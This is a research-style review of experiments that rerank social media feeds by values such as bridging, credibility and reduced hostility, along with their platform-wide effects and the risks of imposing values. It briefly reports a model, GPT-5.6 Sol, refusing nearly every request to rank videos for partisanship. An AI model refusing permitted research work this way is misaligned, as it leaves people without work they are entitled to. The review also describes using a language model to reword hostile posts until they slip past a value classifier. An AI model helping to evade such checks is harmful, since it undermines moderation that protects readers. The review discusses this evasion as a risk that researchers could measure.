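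The intelligence-based feed is meant to make the group's judgment more accurate by showing people arguments that their own side overlooks. Bridging is meant to increase agreement, which can make beliefs less accurate. Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 40% and 80%, an average of 60%, and the event then happens. If a feed had moved both estimates to 50%, the two people would have agreed, but their average would have been further from the truth.

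Burton and colleagues measured agreement on three matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. They measured accuracy on three predictions that nobody could check until after the experiment, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each feed and calculated how often a group from one feed did better than a group from another. A figure of 50% means no difference.

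| Compared with | Bridging: more agreement | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Bridging | | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | | |

Bridging produced more agreement than personalized engagement ranking but less than a random selection of posts. The intelligence-based feed led to more accurate beliefs than three of the other feeds, but plain engagement ranking did much better. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* says that the intelligence-based feed beat "engagement-based ranking", but the 2024 results support this only for personalized engagement ranking.

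The personalized engagement feed, the one most like those on real platforms, left people with the least agreement and the least accurate beliefs. Yet they rated its posts 0.30 to 0.71 SD more insightful than people rated the posts in the other feeds, and gave it the most upvotes. The plain engagement feed did well on accuracy, but people considered its posts the least civil and the most emotional. A platform that asks its users which feed is more informative could therefore choose one that leaves them with less accurate beliefs.

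The ratings are stronger evidence than the results for beliefs. About 200 people saw each feed, and each group contained 100 of them. Averages over 100 people vary little, so one group can beat another most of the time even if the difference between individuals is tiny. If the effect were the same on every topic, the 72% in the table would correspond to a difference of about 0.06 SD between individuals, which is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. However, the effects varied widely between topics.

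Three predictions are also a very small sample for measuring accuracy. One was that Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of July 2023, which was false. Any feed that made people more pessimistic about Biden therefore looks accurate, whether or not its arguments were good. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen says the algorithms were deliberately "highly simplified" and describes the work as a beginning.

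### Trading credibility against the platform's order

*Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) estimates the credibility of posts by combining human ratings with a language model that reads news articles. It defines a post's credibility as the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would consider it not misleading.

The human ratings come from X's Community Notes. Each note states whether a post is misleading, and other users rate the note as helpful or not. The researchers count a "helpful" rating as a vote for the note's verdict and a "not helpful" rating as a vote against it. The system also retrieves news articles related to the post and gives them to GPT-4o, whose verdict counts as ten more votes.

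Suppose a note calls a post misleading, and 30 people rate the note helpful and 10 unhelpful. Then 10 of the 40 votes favour the post, so its credibility is 0.25. If GPT-4o also classifies the post as misleading, that adds ten votes against it, and its credibility falls to 10 out of 50, or 0.20. The model's votes would hardly change the score if there were thousands of ratings, but would determine it entirely if there were none.

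The system then looks for an order that puts credible posts near the top without moving posts too far from where the platform placed them. It chooses the order with the highest value of

q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ − αD

where c₁ is the credibility of the post in first place, q₁ is the probability that the user sees that place, and so on down the feed. D is the total number of places that all the posts have moved. The weight α determines how much each move costs.

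For example, X might rank three posts, A, B and C, with credibilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The user sees the post in first place with a probability of 0.8, the second with 0.64 and the third with 0.512. The table shows the platform's order and the highest-value orders for α = 0.05 and α = 0.02.

| Order | Expected credibility | Places moved (D) | Value if α = 0.05 | Value if α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
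| A, B, C | 1.146 | 0 | 1.146 | 1.146 |
| B, A, C | 1.258 | 2 | **1.158** | 1.218 |
| B, C, A | 1.334 | 4 | 1.134 | **1.254** |

A higher α means a larger penalty for moving posts. With α at 0.1, the platform's order would stay as it is. At 0.05, the doubtful post A drops one place, and at 0.02 it drops to the bottom. The method doesn't need the platform's own scores, so it could run in a browser extension.

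Bayiz and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,165 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. For claims from 2024, giving the model articles retrieved from a news service improved its agreement with PolitiFact by 12% on one measure. The service had no articles from before 2024, so for older claims the system retrieved later articles, which seems to have made the model less accurate. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, but they also need relevant evidence.

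The researchers simulated feeds by ordering posts from the Community Notes data by number of likes, and no users tested the reranked feeds. They report that their method came within 7% of the best possible trade-off between likes and credibility. This figure measures how well the method works without knowing the platform's scores, not how much more accurate a real feed would become. Posts that have attracted Community Notes are also not typical of what people see.

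Bayiz and colleagues calculate the credibility score by counting ratings, without the agreement across viewpoints that X requires before it publishes a note. A large group from one side could therefore lower the score of a true post it dislikes. The model would also presumably label a post that makes no factual claim, such as a joke or a holiday photo, as not misleading. With no notes against it, such a post would get a perfect score and could rank above a careful news report that some readers dispute.

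### What an experiment on real feeds would have to measure

No published experiment appears to have reranked people's real feeds by honesty or accuracy and measured how this affected them. In the closest experiment, Stray and colleagues tested the Add News ranker, which did not detectably improve people's knowledge of the news. The ranker selected articles by outlet and topic, without checking whether each one was true.

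An experiment would have to test whether the new feed contained fewer falsehoods. Fact-checkers could check a random sample of posts from the old and new feeds without knowing which feed each post came from. The classifier's own scores cannot show this, because a feed sorted by those scores will always look better on them. The fact-checkers would also have to compare the classifier's errors on left-leaning and right-leaning posts, because it could make a feed more accurate on average while wrongly demoting true posts from one side.

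The main outcome would be what people believe, and researchers would have to ask about true claims as well as false ones. Suppose someone believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. After a month with the new feed, the figures are 60% and 20%. The person now believes half as many falsehoods but is no better at telling true from false, because the gap is still 40 points. A feed full of warnings and corrections could have this effect by making people doubt everything.

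Researchers would also have to ask people how informative they found the feed and report the answers separately from the accuracy of people's beliefs, because the two diverged in Burton and colleagues' experiment. People's own posts and replies would show whether they had begun to share more accurate claims or had only begun to use the vocabulary of evidence.

Researchers could test which meaning of honesty matters by giving one group a feed ranked by a text-only "honest" classifier, another a feed ranked by checked evidence, and a third the platform's ordinary feed. If both new feeds improved people's beliefs equally, a platform could use the text-only classifier, which costs less. If only the evidence-based feed improved them, a "more honesty" setting that relied on the text alone would mislead the people who chose it.

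## What could happen if a whole platform changed its ranking

Even the largest field experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users. Everyone else went on posting and sharing as before, so the experiments could measure how people react to a different feed, but not how a platform changes when everyone has one. A platform-wide change could have a larger effect, because fewer people would see hostile posts and share them, or a smaller one, because people who write hostile posts would look for ways around the new ranking.

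### How sharing multiplies the effect

Suppose a platform first shows a hostile post to 100 people, and every ten people who see it bring in eight more by sharing it. The first 100 bring in 80, those 80 bring in 64, and so on until the post has 500 views. If a new ranking lets through only a share s of the views at each step, the total becomes

v = 100s / (1 − 0.8s)

With s = 0.5, the post gets 83 views. Someone whose own feed changed in an experiment would still see half as many hostile posts as before, because everyone else would keep sharing them. If the platform changed every feed the same way, that person would see a sixth as many as before.

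Changes in sharing add less when the downranking is already strong. The ten-day experiment on X kept about 90% of hostile political posts out of view. In this simple model, applying the same ranking to everyone would raise that to about 98%. People's feelings could still change more than this suggests if their friends also became less hostile. Stray and colleagues expect such network effects to further reduce polarization, citing research that less polarized users like and share less polarizing content. Their six-month experiment could not measure these effects.

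When a company tests a new ranking on half its users, the test underestimates the effect. The control group also sees fewer hostile posts, because its friends in the other half share fewer of them, and this makes the two groups more alike. Assigning whole countries or communities to one ranking would avoid most of this problem, but would leave the company with far fewer groups to compare.

Experiments can also overestimate the effect. If a whole platform changed its ranking, people who enjoy hostile posts could visit the writers' profiles directly or switch to another app, and the writers could move there too.

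### How writers respond to what a feed rewards

In the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, Kevin Munger argues that the reactions of an audience affect the people who produce posts far more than the posts affect the audience. If he is right, experiments on individual readers miss the largest effect of ranking. Clementson (2026) similarly argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that a ranking system rewards some messages, writers learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. This could explain how a feed can have little short-term effect on its readers' opinions and still do harm. But Clementson's article is a commentary, and neither writer shows how large the effect is.

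There is evidence that some producers post what the ranking rewards. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of platform staff and academics, along with public and leaked evidence. It cites a 2019 Facebook analysis of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. People outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them. They mainly reposted copied content that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

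X makes it easier to find out what its ranking rewards by publishing the code, which Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to do every month, according to PPC Land. Mick uses an AI model to turn the releases into lists of what "the algorithm likes". In December, for example, a reader copying a post's link was worth 20 points, while a like was worth less than one. The code also mentions a check for "copy link bait", so X apparently expects writers to ask readers to copy their links. The Knight First Amendment Institute identified gaming of the ranking as a risk in 2023, when Twitter released its code.

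A feed that rewarded respect could use the same incentives to make writers more respectful. It could also teach them to sound respectful.

### Rewording a hostile post

A commentator who wants people to distrust supporters of an invented Orange Party might first write: "Orange voters are liars. Never work with one, never live next to one, and never believe their crime figures." This post expresses four of the eight AAPA attitudes (partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship, social distance and biased evaluation of facts), which is enough for the classifier in the ten-day experiment to flag it.

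The commentator tries again: "I worry about my Orange neighbours. They're kind people, and it hurts to see them fall for crime figures their party made up."

The table compares the two versions with a plain notice about a council meeting. It gives each post's AAPA count and its score under B − ½P − ½T, the formula one ranker in the six-month experiment used to reward constructive qualities (B) and penalize divisive (P) and toxic (T) ones. The ratings are invented.

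| Post | AAPA count | B | P | T | Ranker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 4 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.60 |
| Second version | 1 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Council notice | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The second version avoids the AAPA penalty and ranks above the council notice because it sounds compassionate and personal. Its accusation that the party invented the figures may reach more people than the open insult would have.

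The commentator could also keep the wording but split the post in two, so that each half expresses only two attitudes. Or they could put the insult in a picture, which the AAPA classifier did not receive. None of this takes much skill, because a value classifier works from a definition in ordinary language. A writer can give that definition to a language model, ask for twenty versions of a post and publish the one with the best score.

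Rewording a post to avoid a lower ranking can still do some good, since readers may react less angrily to the new version and politicians may insult people less if insults reduce their reach. But the annotation tests and field experiments used posts by people who had no reason to try to fool the classifier, so its accuracy could fall once people do. Researchers could measure this by paying writers to get a hostile message past a classifier, then testing how the reworded posts affect readers' feelings toward the other party.

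Signals that depend on other users' reactions are harder for an author to fake alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms measure whether different kinds of people engage with a post. In a Facebook study of comments from 2020, those that attracted a politically diverse audience tended to be more respectful and helpful.

However, opponents can manipulate reactions. Facebook developed an algorithm to demote "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but provoke many hateful comments. According to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a *New York Times* report by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), Facebook used the algorithm only in groups, not on pages. Two people familiar with the decision said a wider rollout would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, a Facebook executive, disputed this explanation and said attackers could have reduced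 a page's reach by filling it with toxic comments.

### Whether readers start to write like their feed

A platform-wide change could also affect people who aren't trying to game the ranking, if they gradually adopt the language they see. In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on Bluesky, using 235 million posts by 4 million users. They studied three opt-in feeds: News, Science and Blacksky, which centres on Black users.

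The researchers compared people's writing before and after they first engaged with a feed, such as by liking, sharing or commenting. They matched these people with others who had never engaged with that feed but had a similar posting history, including how often they posted, which phrases they used and how emotional their language was. Between about 56,000 and 95,000 people per feed remained after matching.

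People who engaged with a feed came to write more like its posts, in both style and meaning, than the comparison group did. Their language also became more formal. The News and Science feeds mostly affected formality and topics, while the Blacksky feed was also associated with changes in emotional language and pronoun use. Sharing a feed's posts was the most consistent predictor of writing more like them.

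Pal and colleagues attribute these differences to the feeds, but people chose when to engage. Someone who starts a biology degree may begin liking posts in the Science feed and writing about biology in the same month, and matching on earlier posts cannot rule out that explanation. Posting in a feed also counted as engaging with it, so some people may have adapted their writing to take part.

In the experiment by Carrella and colleagues, people replied to political tweets in the style of the tweet. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the Bluesky study, though only for immediate replies. The two studies make it plausible that a less hostile feed would lead people to write less hostile posts, but neither tested this. The Bluesky feeds differed in topic and community, not in how strongly they promoted a value.

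### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

Facebook has come close to testing value-based reranking on its own platform. It asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that they were more likely to consider widely seen posts bad. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and moved those posts down the feed. The value was unusually vague, because Facebook let each user decide what counted as bad.

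The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched this measure, called "sessions". An internal summary that Roose and colleagues obtained described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In a second test, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

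The report does not give the size of either effect or the length of the tests, so it is unclear how much reach the company was willing to leave such posts to keep its visits. A Facebook spokesman said the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. Still, the tests show that a penalty's strength can matter as much commercially as the value chosen. The ten-day experiment used a very strong penalty, and a company might not keep one like it if visits fell.

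Cunningham and colleagues report that companies can look for an innocuous survey question that supports a more controversial kind of demotion. Former employees have said that Facebook chose a question as general as "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

### What longer company tests found

The fall in sessions might not have lasted. Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, and Cunningham and colleagues give two examples of misleading early results.

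YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people watched 0.5% less. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users by removing many of the quality scores from their ranking, including those meant to reduce clickbait. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month and were more active by most measures. After two years, however, they were less active than other users.

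The workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality scores make people more likely to keep using a platform. Cunningham and colleagues define quality as a score that doesn't depend on who reads the post, a definition that also fits the AAPA count. But clickbait disappoints the person who clicks on it, whereas people may enjoy an attack on the other party and miss it when it is gone. If visits recover after a platform removes clickbait, that is therefore weak evidence that they would recover after it removed hostility. Much of the evidence also comes from leaked documents or company staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many unsuccessful tests are missing.

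The workshop's conclusions about attitudes are less encouraging. Changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. The reduction of 0.027 SD in the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues fits this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues caution that small effects on individuals do not mean that platforms have no effect on society, partly because publishers say they are sensitive to changes in ranking.

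### What X says about tone and what its code rewards

Musk has repeatedly said that X should be less negative. In January 2025, Social Media Today reported that he had complained that negative posts increased the time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent. He said the goal was "unregretted user-seconds". In June 2026, after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that X felt more aggressive than ever, Musk replied that the algorithm needed a "complete overhaul", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

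In July, X fixed a fault that may have pushed too many posts from outside people's networks into their feeds. MediaPost described the fault as a possible factor in the app's volatility. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that by October, X was developing models to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it. Reading time is another form of engagement, and people can spend a long time reading posts that make them angry.

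X adapted its ranking model from the code of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. The model only predicts users' reactions, and the published formula doesn't score posts for any stated value, although X's use of Grok can give the impression that an AI model chooses posts for their merits.

A separate part of the system, called Grox, classifies posts. In the May 2026 release, its tasks included detecting spam, sorting posts into categories and enforcing X's rules. X therefore already has the means to label posts for a value and could add the result to its formula as another term.

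Mick found two features that come closer to ranking by tone. Once X labels a post as an insult aimed at people, it does not recommend the post to anyone who doesn't follow the author. X has also written code for a "negativity" measure, so far switched off, that cuts a post's score by 70% for readers who don't follow the author. The cut applies to posts with more than seven reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual, so it would penalize an appeal for flood victims with 100 likes and 12 reposts but not an insult with 100 likes and five reposts.

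Other companies score content for particular qualities. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube predicts whether videos are sensational or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether posts share "knowledge and advice". Pinterest says that signals other than engagement help it act on its commitment to inclusivity, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Its example is a user who asks to see a certain body type, hair pattern or skin tone, which is closer to a personal filter than to ranking all posts by inclusivity.

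No large platform appears to have published an experiment that ranked its feed by a value stated in words and measured the effect on users' attitudes. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily get enough participants for one, whereas universities struggle to recruit large groups.

### Controls that few people use

Platforms could let users choose a value instead of choosing one for everyone. Threads lets users choose the content of their feed with "Your Algo", and Bluesky users can pick MySky, the feed that takes account of whether posts are constructive. Such controls change the whole platform only if many people use them.

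Most companies at the workshop said no more than a few percent of their users use any ranking control apart from following accounts. One had increased participation as much as tenfold by prompting people or making the control easier to find. The default setting matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on an option to hide the number of likes, which 0.72% of people turned on themselves and 35% kept when it was on by default.

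In the sharing model, suppose a feed halves its users' chance of seeing a hostile post at each step, and its users are spread evenly across the platform. If 1% of people use this feed, the post's total views fall from 500 to 488. If 35% use it, views fall to 243, and people who kept their old feed also see fewer hostile posts. A platform that lets users choose therefore still has a large influence through the feed it sets as the default.

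Some workshop participants thought language models could make controls more popular, because people could describe what they want in their own words. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. In the Bluesky study by Popowski and colleagues, an interview improved people's feeds, but the participants were paid to answer the questions, so the study doesn't settle this disagreement.

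### Simulated platforms

Researchers who cannot change a whole platform can simulate one, with language models playing the users. An early example is *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms* (2023) by Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, which Stray and colleagues cite as part of the evidence that other algorithms could reduce polarization. The simulated users, based on respondents to a US election survey, read and shared news articles and could like or comment on each other's posts.

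The researchers compared three feeds. One showed popular posts from the accounts each user followed, another showed popular posts from everyone, and the third, a bridging feed, favoured posts that people with opposing politics had liked. The bridging feed led to more constructive and less toxic conversations across party lines than the other two.

In a simulation, unlike in the field experiments, everyone's feed can change at once and users can respond to each other. But the result depends on whether a language model behaves like the person it is playing. Companies train their models to be polite and to avoid some political content. In the YouTube test by Ghasemian and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly every request to rank videos for partisanship. A model trained this way may play an angry partisan too gently and make any feed look more civil than it would be. Simulated users also don't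 earn a living from their reach, so they have little reason to look for ways around a classifier unless the researchers build in an incentive.

Researchers can check how fragile a result is by repeating the simulation with different models, prompts and user profiles. If the bridging feed does best with one model and worst with another, the choice of model is driving the result. Researchers can also simulate past experiments. A good simulation should show little change in polarization when Facebook's feed becomes chronological, and a small increase in warmth when hostile posts on X move down. They would need to use experiments published after the model was trained, because otherwise the results might be in its training data. Passing these tests would make a simulation's predictions about individual readers more credible, but no real platform-wide experiment exists to check its predictions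 about creators.

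## Who decides the values, and the risks of imposing them

A platform that ranked everyone's feed by a value such as respect for political opponents would be trying to influence millions of people who never asked for it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the effects, who chose the value, how the ranking treats people with good reason to be angry, and whether anyone can check or refuse the ranking.

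### Influence that people don't notice

Few participants in the ten-day experiment on X could tell what the extension was doing. Piccardi and colleagues trained a model to guess from participants' written comments whether the extension had altered their feed, and its accuracy was about chance. This would be concerning if a whole platform changed feeds this way, because people can't object to a change they don't notice.

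The experiment also shows how someone could misuse the method. Participants became colder toward the other party when the extension used the same classifier to find and add hostile posts. In a system that ranks by a weighted sum, an operator could promote such posts just by changing the sign of one weight. More subtly, an operator could penalize hostility toward only one party, and individual users would have little chance of noticing.

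Piccardi and colleagues reply that platforms such as X already intervene in people's feeds, so their own reordering adds no extra risk. This is a good answer to anyone who considers the existing feed neutral. Milli and colleagues found that the political tweets Twitter selected made readers feel worse about the other party, and Twitter had not asked their permission. But that doesn't justify influencing readers in another way they didn't ask for. Participants in Piccardi's experiment had also agreed to take part and could leave without penalty, whereas someone whose friends or customers are all on one platform can't easily leave it.

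A platform could answer much of this objection by announcing the change and letting people switch it off. The field experiments did not test whether the ranking still works when people know exactly what it does. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia and colleagues report that conservatives tended to become more hostile when the feed blurred posts behind a warning than when it ranked them by engagement. A notice in the settings menu is less intrusive than repeated warnings on posts, so this is only weak evidence that openness could reduce the effect. If the ranking worked only on people who were unaware of it, it would be hard to defend.

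### When an angry post is right

Suppose the governing Orange Party closes polling stations in districts that usually vote for the Green Party, then narrowly wins an election. A Green supporter writes: "The Orange Party closed our polling stations and stole this election, and its voters cheered. Nobody should work with these people or trust them again."

The table applies the eight prompts from the ten-day experiment to this invented post. The answers are inferred from the prompts' wording, and a model could answer differently.

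| Attitude | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Yes | The post expresses dislike of Orange voters |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Yes | The prompt's examples include "challenging the legitimacy of election results" |
| Support for partisan violence | No | The post contains no threat |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | No | The post supports no candidate |
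| Opposition to bipartisanship | Yes | "Nobody should work with these people" |
| Social distrust | No | The writer distrusts Orange supporters, not people in general |
| Social distance | Yes | The prompt covers terms that increase distrust |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Yes | The post takes a side on a controversial issue |

A score of five would move the post down 150 places from third. The second "yes" is perverse, since the writer is defending fair elections, but the post would meet the threshold of four without it. The post would also score five if the Orange Party had closed nothing and the writer were simply a bad loser, because the model is given only the text.

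An Orange spokesperson might answer, "The election was fair, and the closures saved money." This reply also takes a side, but it probably expresses none of the other attitudes, so it would stay where it was. If the accusation is true, the ranking has hidden an angry but accurate post while leaving a calm, false reply in place.

Defenders can point out that the rule penalizes the way people make an accusation, not the accusation itself. A post reporting that a court had found the closures illegal would probably stay up. But that post depends on a court ruling, and the people who lost their polling station are likely to be angry before there is one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger can be appropriate in response to injustice, and they recommend balancing several values instead of pursuing one alone. Existing moderation already makes this kind of mistake. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues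 cite research in which members of minority groups reported that platforms had mistaken their posts for hate speech when they called out racism or repeated abuse they had received.

A narrower definition would help. A classifier could penalize contempt for ordinary voters but ignore accusations against parties, governments and officials. The Green supporter's post would still lose some reach for its last sentence, but the writer could drop that sentence and keep the accusation. Recent models could probably make this distinction, although they would still have trouble with posts that attack both a party and its voters.

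### Whether the burden falls equally on both parties

A rule worded the same way for both parties can still affect one more than the other. In the X experiment, the share of political posts that the classifier flagged was about a fifth larger in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats'.

This comparison divides the posts by the reader's party. A hostile post in a Republican's feed may come from another Republican, or from a Democrat whom the reader likes to argue with, so the comparison doesn't show whose posts the rule would push down. Checking for partisan censorship would require a breakdown by the author's party, which Piccardi and colleagues did not publish.

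They reply that the definitions come from research that treats the eight attitudes as threats to democracy whichever party they come from, and that they detected no difference between the parties in how the new feed affected people. The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial difference. More importantly, the objection is about how the feed treats people who write posts, and this result only covers its effect on people who read them. Republicans and Democrats could warm to each other equally even if the feed hid twice as many posts by one party's supporters as by the other's.

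Even a breakdown by author wouldn't settle the matter. If one party's supporters posted more threats, an accurate classifier would flag more of their posts, and equal shares would be a sign of bias. The charge of partisanship has therefore been neither proven nor refuted.

### Whether less animosity is the right goal

Disliking a political group can be reasonable, for instance if it wants to take away one's rights. Researchers often justify reducing animosity anyway by arguing that it endangers democracy. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about norms such as checks and balances. But a correlation between animosity and weak support for democratic norms does not establish that one causes the other, because people who dislike their opponents may differ from others in many ways.

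Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested the causal claim by changing people's feelings and measuring what else changed. Four of their five experiments used a trust game. The first player gets some money and can send part of it to the second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, so $5 becomes $15, and the second player decides how much, if any, to return.

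Every participant was the second player, and the researchers led them to believe that the first player supported the other party. At random, some participants got partners who trusted them with a large share of the money in all three rounds, and others got partners who sent nothing. The partner's choice seemed to depend mainly on the participant's party. In the fifth experiment, participants instead read corrections of common misperceptions about the other party and thought about a friend who supported it.

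The researchers then asked about specific political choices as well as general attitudes. Some participants considered situations in which their own party could gain by breaking a democratic norm. Others learned how their representative in Congress had voted, so the researchers could test whether less hostile people judge their own side more critically.

Being trusted made people feel much warmer toward the other party and more comfortable with the idea of meeting its supporters. It did not increase their support for democratic norms or bipartisanship, or change how they judged their representatives. Across the five experiments, with 12,341 participants, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood estimate that they undid the equivalent of three decades of rising animosity. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that their altered feed undid about three years' worth. If the larger reduction didn't strengthen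 people's commitment to democracy, the smaller one is unlikely to, at least right away.

Other evidence from the United States is consistent with this. In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested three earlier treatments on 8,385 people and reached the conclusion stated in the title. In the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues also measured the seven attitudes besides animosity that their classifier covers. People who saw less hostility became somewhat less biased about political facts, and people who saw more became somewhat more opposed to bipartisanship, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

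Broockman and colleagues measured only immediate effects, so years of friendlier feelings might still make a difference. Their treatments were also much better at reducing animosity than at increasing it, so the experiments leave open whether a more hostile feed would damage democratic norms. That question matters to anyone who supports reranking to keep things from getting worse.

Results from other countries are more favourable. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies, in which researchers told some participants that people on opposite sides often have a lot in common and asked them to name three similarities. People became less willing to discriminate against political opponents and more supportive of democratic principles, but not in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American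 polarization may be too high for an experiment to reduce. But the trust game reduced it considerably without changing Americans' support for democratic norms, so it seems more likely that feelings about opponents and support for norms are less closely connected in the United States. The exercise may also have changed people's views on rights directly, by making them think about what they share. The main reranking experiments recruited only Americans, so researchers would need to repeat them in other countries to find out whether a different feed can strengthen democratic norms there.

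Stray and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some scholars doubt the link between animosity and antidemocratic attitudes. They also call disagreement and conflict "a basic feature of democracy", and they aim to make destructive conflict constructive without eliminating it or enforcing consensus. This is a good answer to the charge that they want everyone to get along, but their questions about warmth, friendship, empathy and violence don't test whether they achieved that aim. People may feel warmer toward opponents because they have learned to argue respectfully or because they have stopped following the argument. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could measure whether people with altered feeds still protest and criticize their own party, and whether they can describe their opponents' views fairly.

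The evidence so far best supports the modest claim that a less hostile feed may make people slightly more comfortable with political opponents as neighbours or friends. Users might not think this benefit justifies a less enjoyable feed, and the six-month experiment found a small decline in their experience.

### Censorship and control of the classifier

Jia and colleagues accept that any ranking poses some risk to free expression, because it must make some posts less visible. They add that no platform can show everything. Even a chronological feed makes older posts less visible, so a low rank alone is not censorship.

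Downranking is clearly milder than removal for readers, who can still find a demoted post on its author's profile or through a link. For the author, it can be almost as severe, because a modest penalty can stop a post from spreading. It is also harder to contest. Authors can notice a removal, complain and perhaps appeal, but if a post gets 40 views instead of 4,000, its author may think it was dull. On the mock platform PolitiFeed, only the blurring, which was visible, made people worry about free expression. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a platform treats authors fairly.

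The reason for a demotion and who controls it also matter. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite cases in which large platforms removed fairly harmless posts, bent their own rules in prominent cases and failed to act in others with grave consequences. A value classifier would give the same companies a more precise tool. To remove a post, a company normally has to claim that it broke a rule, but the company can give a value less weight in ranking any post without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

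Governments could use the tool too. The AAPA prompts classify challenging an election result as an undemocratic practice, so a government that had rigged an election could order platforms to demote posts disputing the result without changing the prompts. Several of Schwartz's values, such as respect, lawfulness and societal security, would also suit a government that wanted obedience. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognize the risk that platforms or governments could use their method to force values on people.

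The company that makes the language model also has power, even if it never sees the feed. If several platforms relied on one model, its mistakes and its policies on political content would affect all of them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that such models may overrepresent Western values, and that this is hard to detect because nobody has objectively correct labels to compare the models' output with.

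Jia and colleagues argue that stating values openly at least gives people something to monitor, whereas engagement ranking promotes values that nobody has written down. They are right, provided the platform publishes its definitions of the values and someone outside the company can test how it applies them. The objection is therefore to unaccountable control over downranking more than to downranking itself, and most proposed remedies try to share or limit that control.

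### Letting users choose

The most direct remedy is to let people set their own values. Kolluri and colleagues argue that no single set of values suits an entire platform, and Alexandria's users don't have to accept the researchers' priorities. But people can choose to keep attacks on the other party, as users did in Milli and colleagues' study, or even ask for more.

Users could also filter out everything that challenges them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can raise or lower a value's share of their feed. Suppose posts expressing tolerance make up between 6% and 30% of the feed for most users. A platform could let people choose any share within that range, so someone who turned tolerance all the way down would still get 6%. But the range would come from feeds that engagement ranking had already shaped, and the platform would take back part of the decision from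 users by setting how wide the range is.

Outside organizations could offer rankings for users to choose from. This is already possible on Bluesky, where the tools Skyfeed and Graze help people build feeds that others can subscribe to. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, lets people join a server whose rules they like. If a church, a newspaper and a university each offered a feed, none of them could impose its values on everyone.

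Competition doesn't guarantee less hostile feeds, though, since a ranker that confirms its users' prejudices might attract the most subscribers. Outside rankers may also need data about what people read, which creates a privacy risk, and they could all use the same few language models. Above all, the platform's default ranking would still determine what most people see, so user choice reduces the problem of imposed values but doesn't remove it.

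### Decisions by groups and panels

By default, a platform could promote posts that people from different groups approve of. No official would have to decide which opinions are acceptable, and a party couldn't promote its own posts without support from the other side. But such a rule can sideline minorities, for example if it scores each post by its lowest approval among the groups the platform counts.

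| Post | Orange supporters | Green supporters | Minority-language speakers | Score with two parties | Score with all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep school lessons in the minority language | 49% | 21% | 90% | 21% | 21% |
| Make parking free on Sundays | 55% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

The post about school lessons ranks below the one about parking, although it matters far more to the people it concerns. Counting the minority as a third group protects it from posts that both parties like and it detests. But this doesn't help the minority put its own concerns in front of others, because an extra group can lower a post's minimum score across groups but never raise it. A platform could reserve some places in the feed for posts with strong support in a small group, but it would then have to decide which groups qualify.

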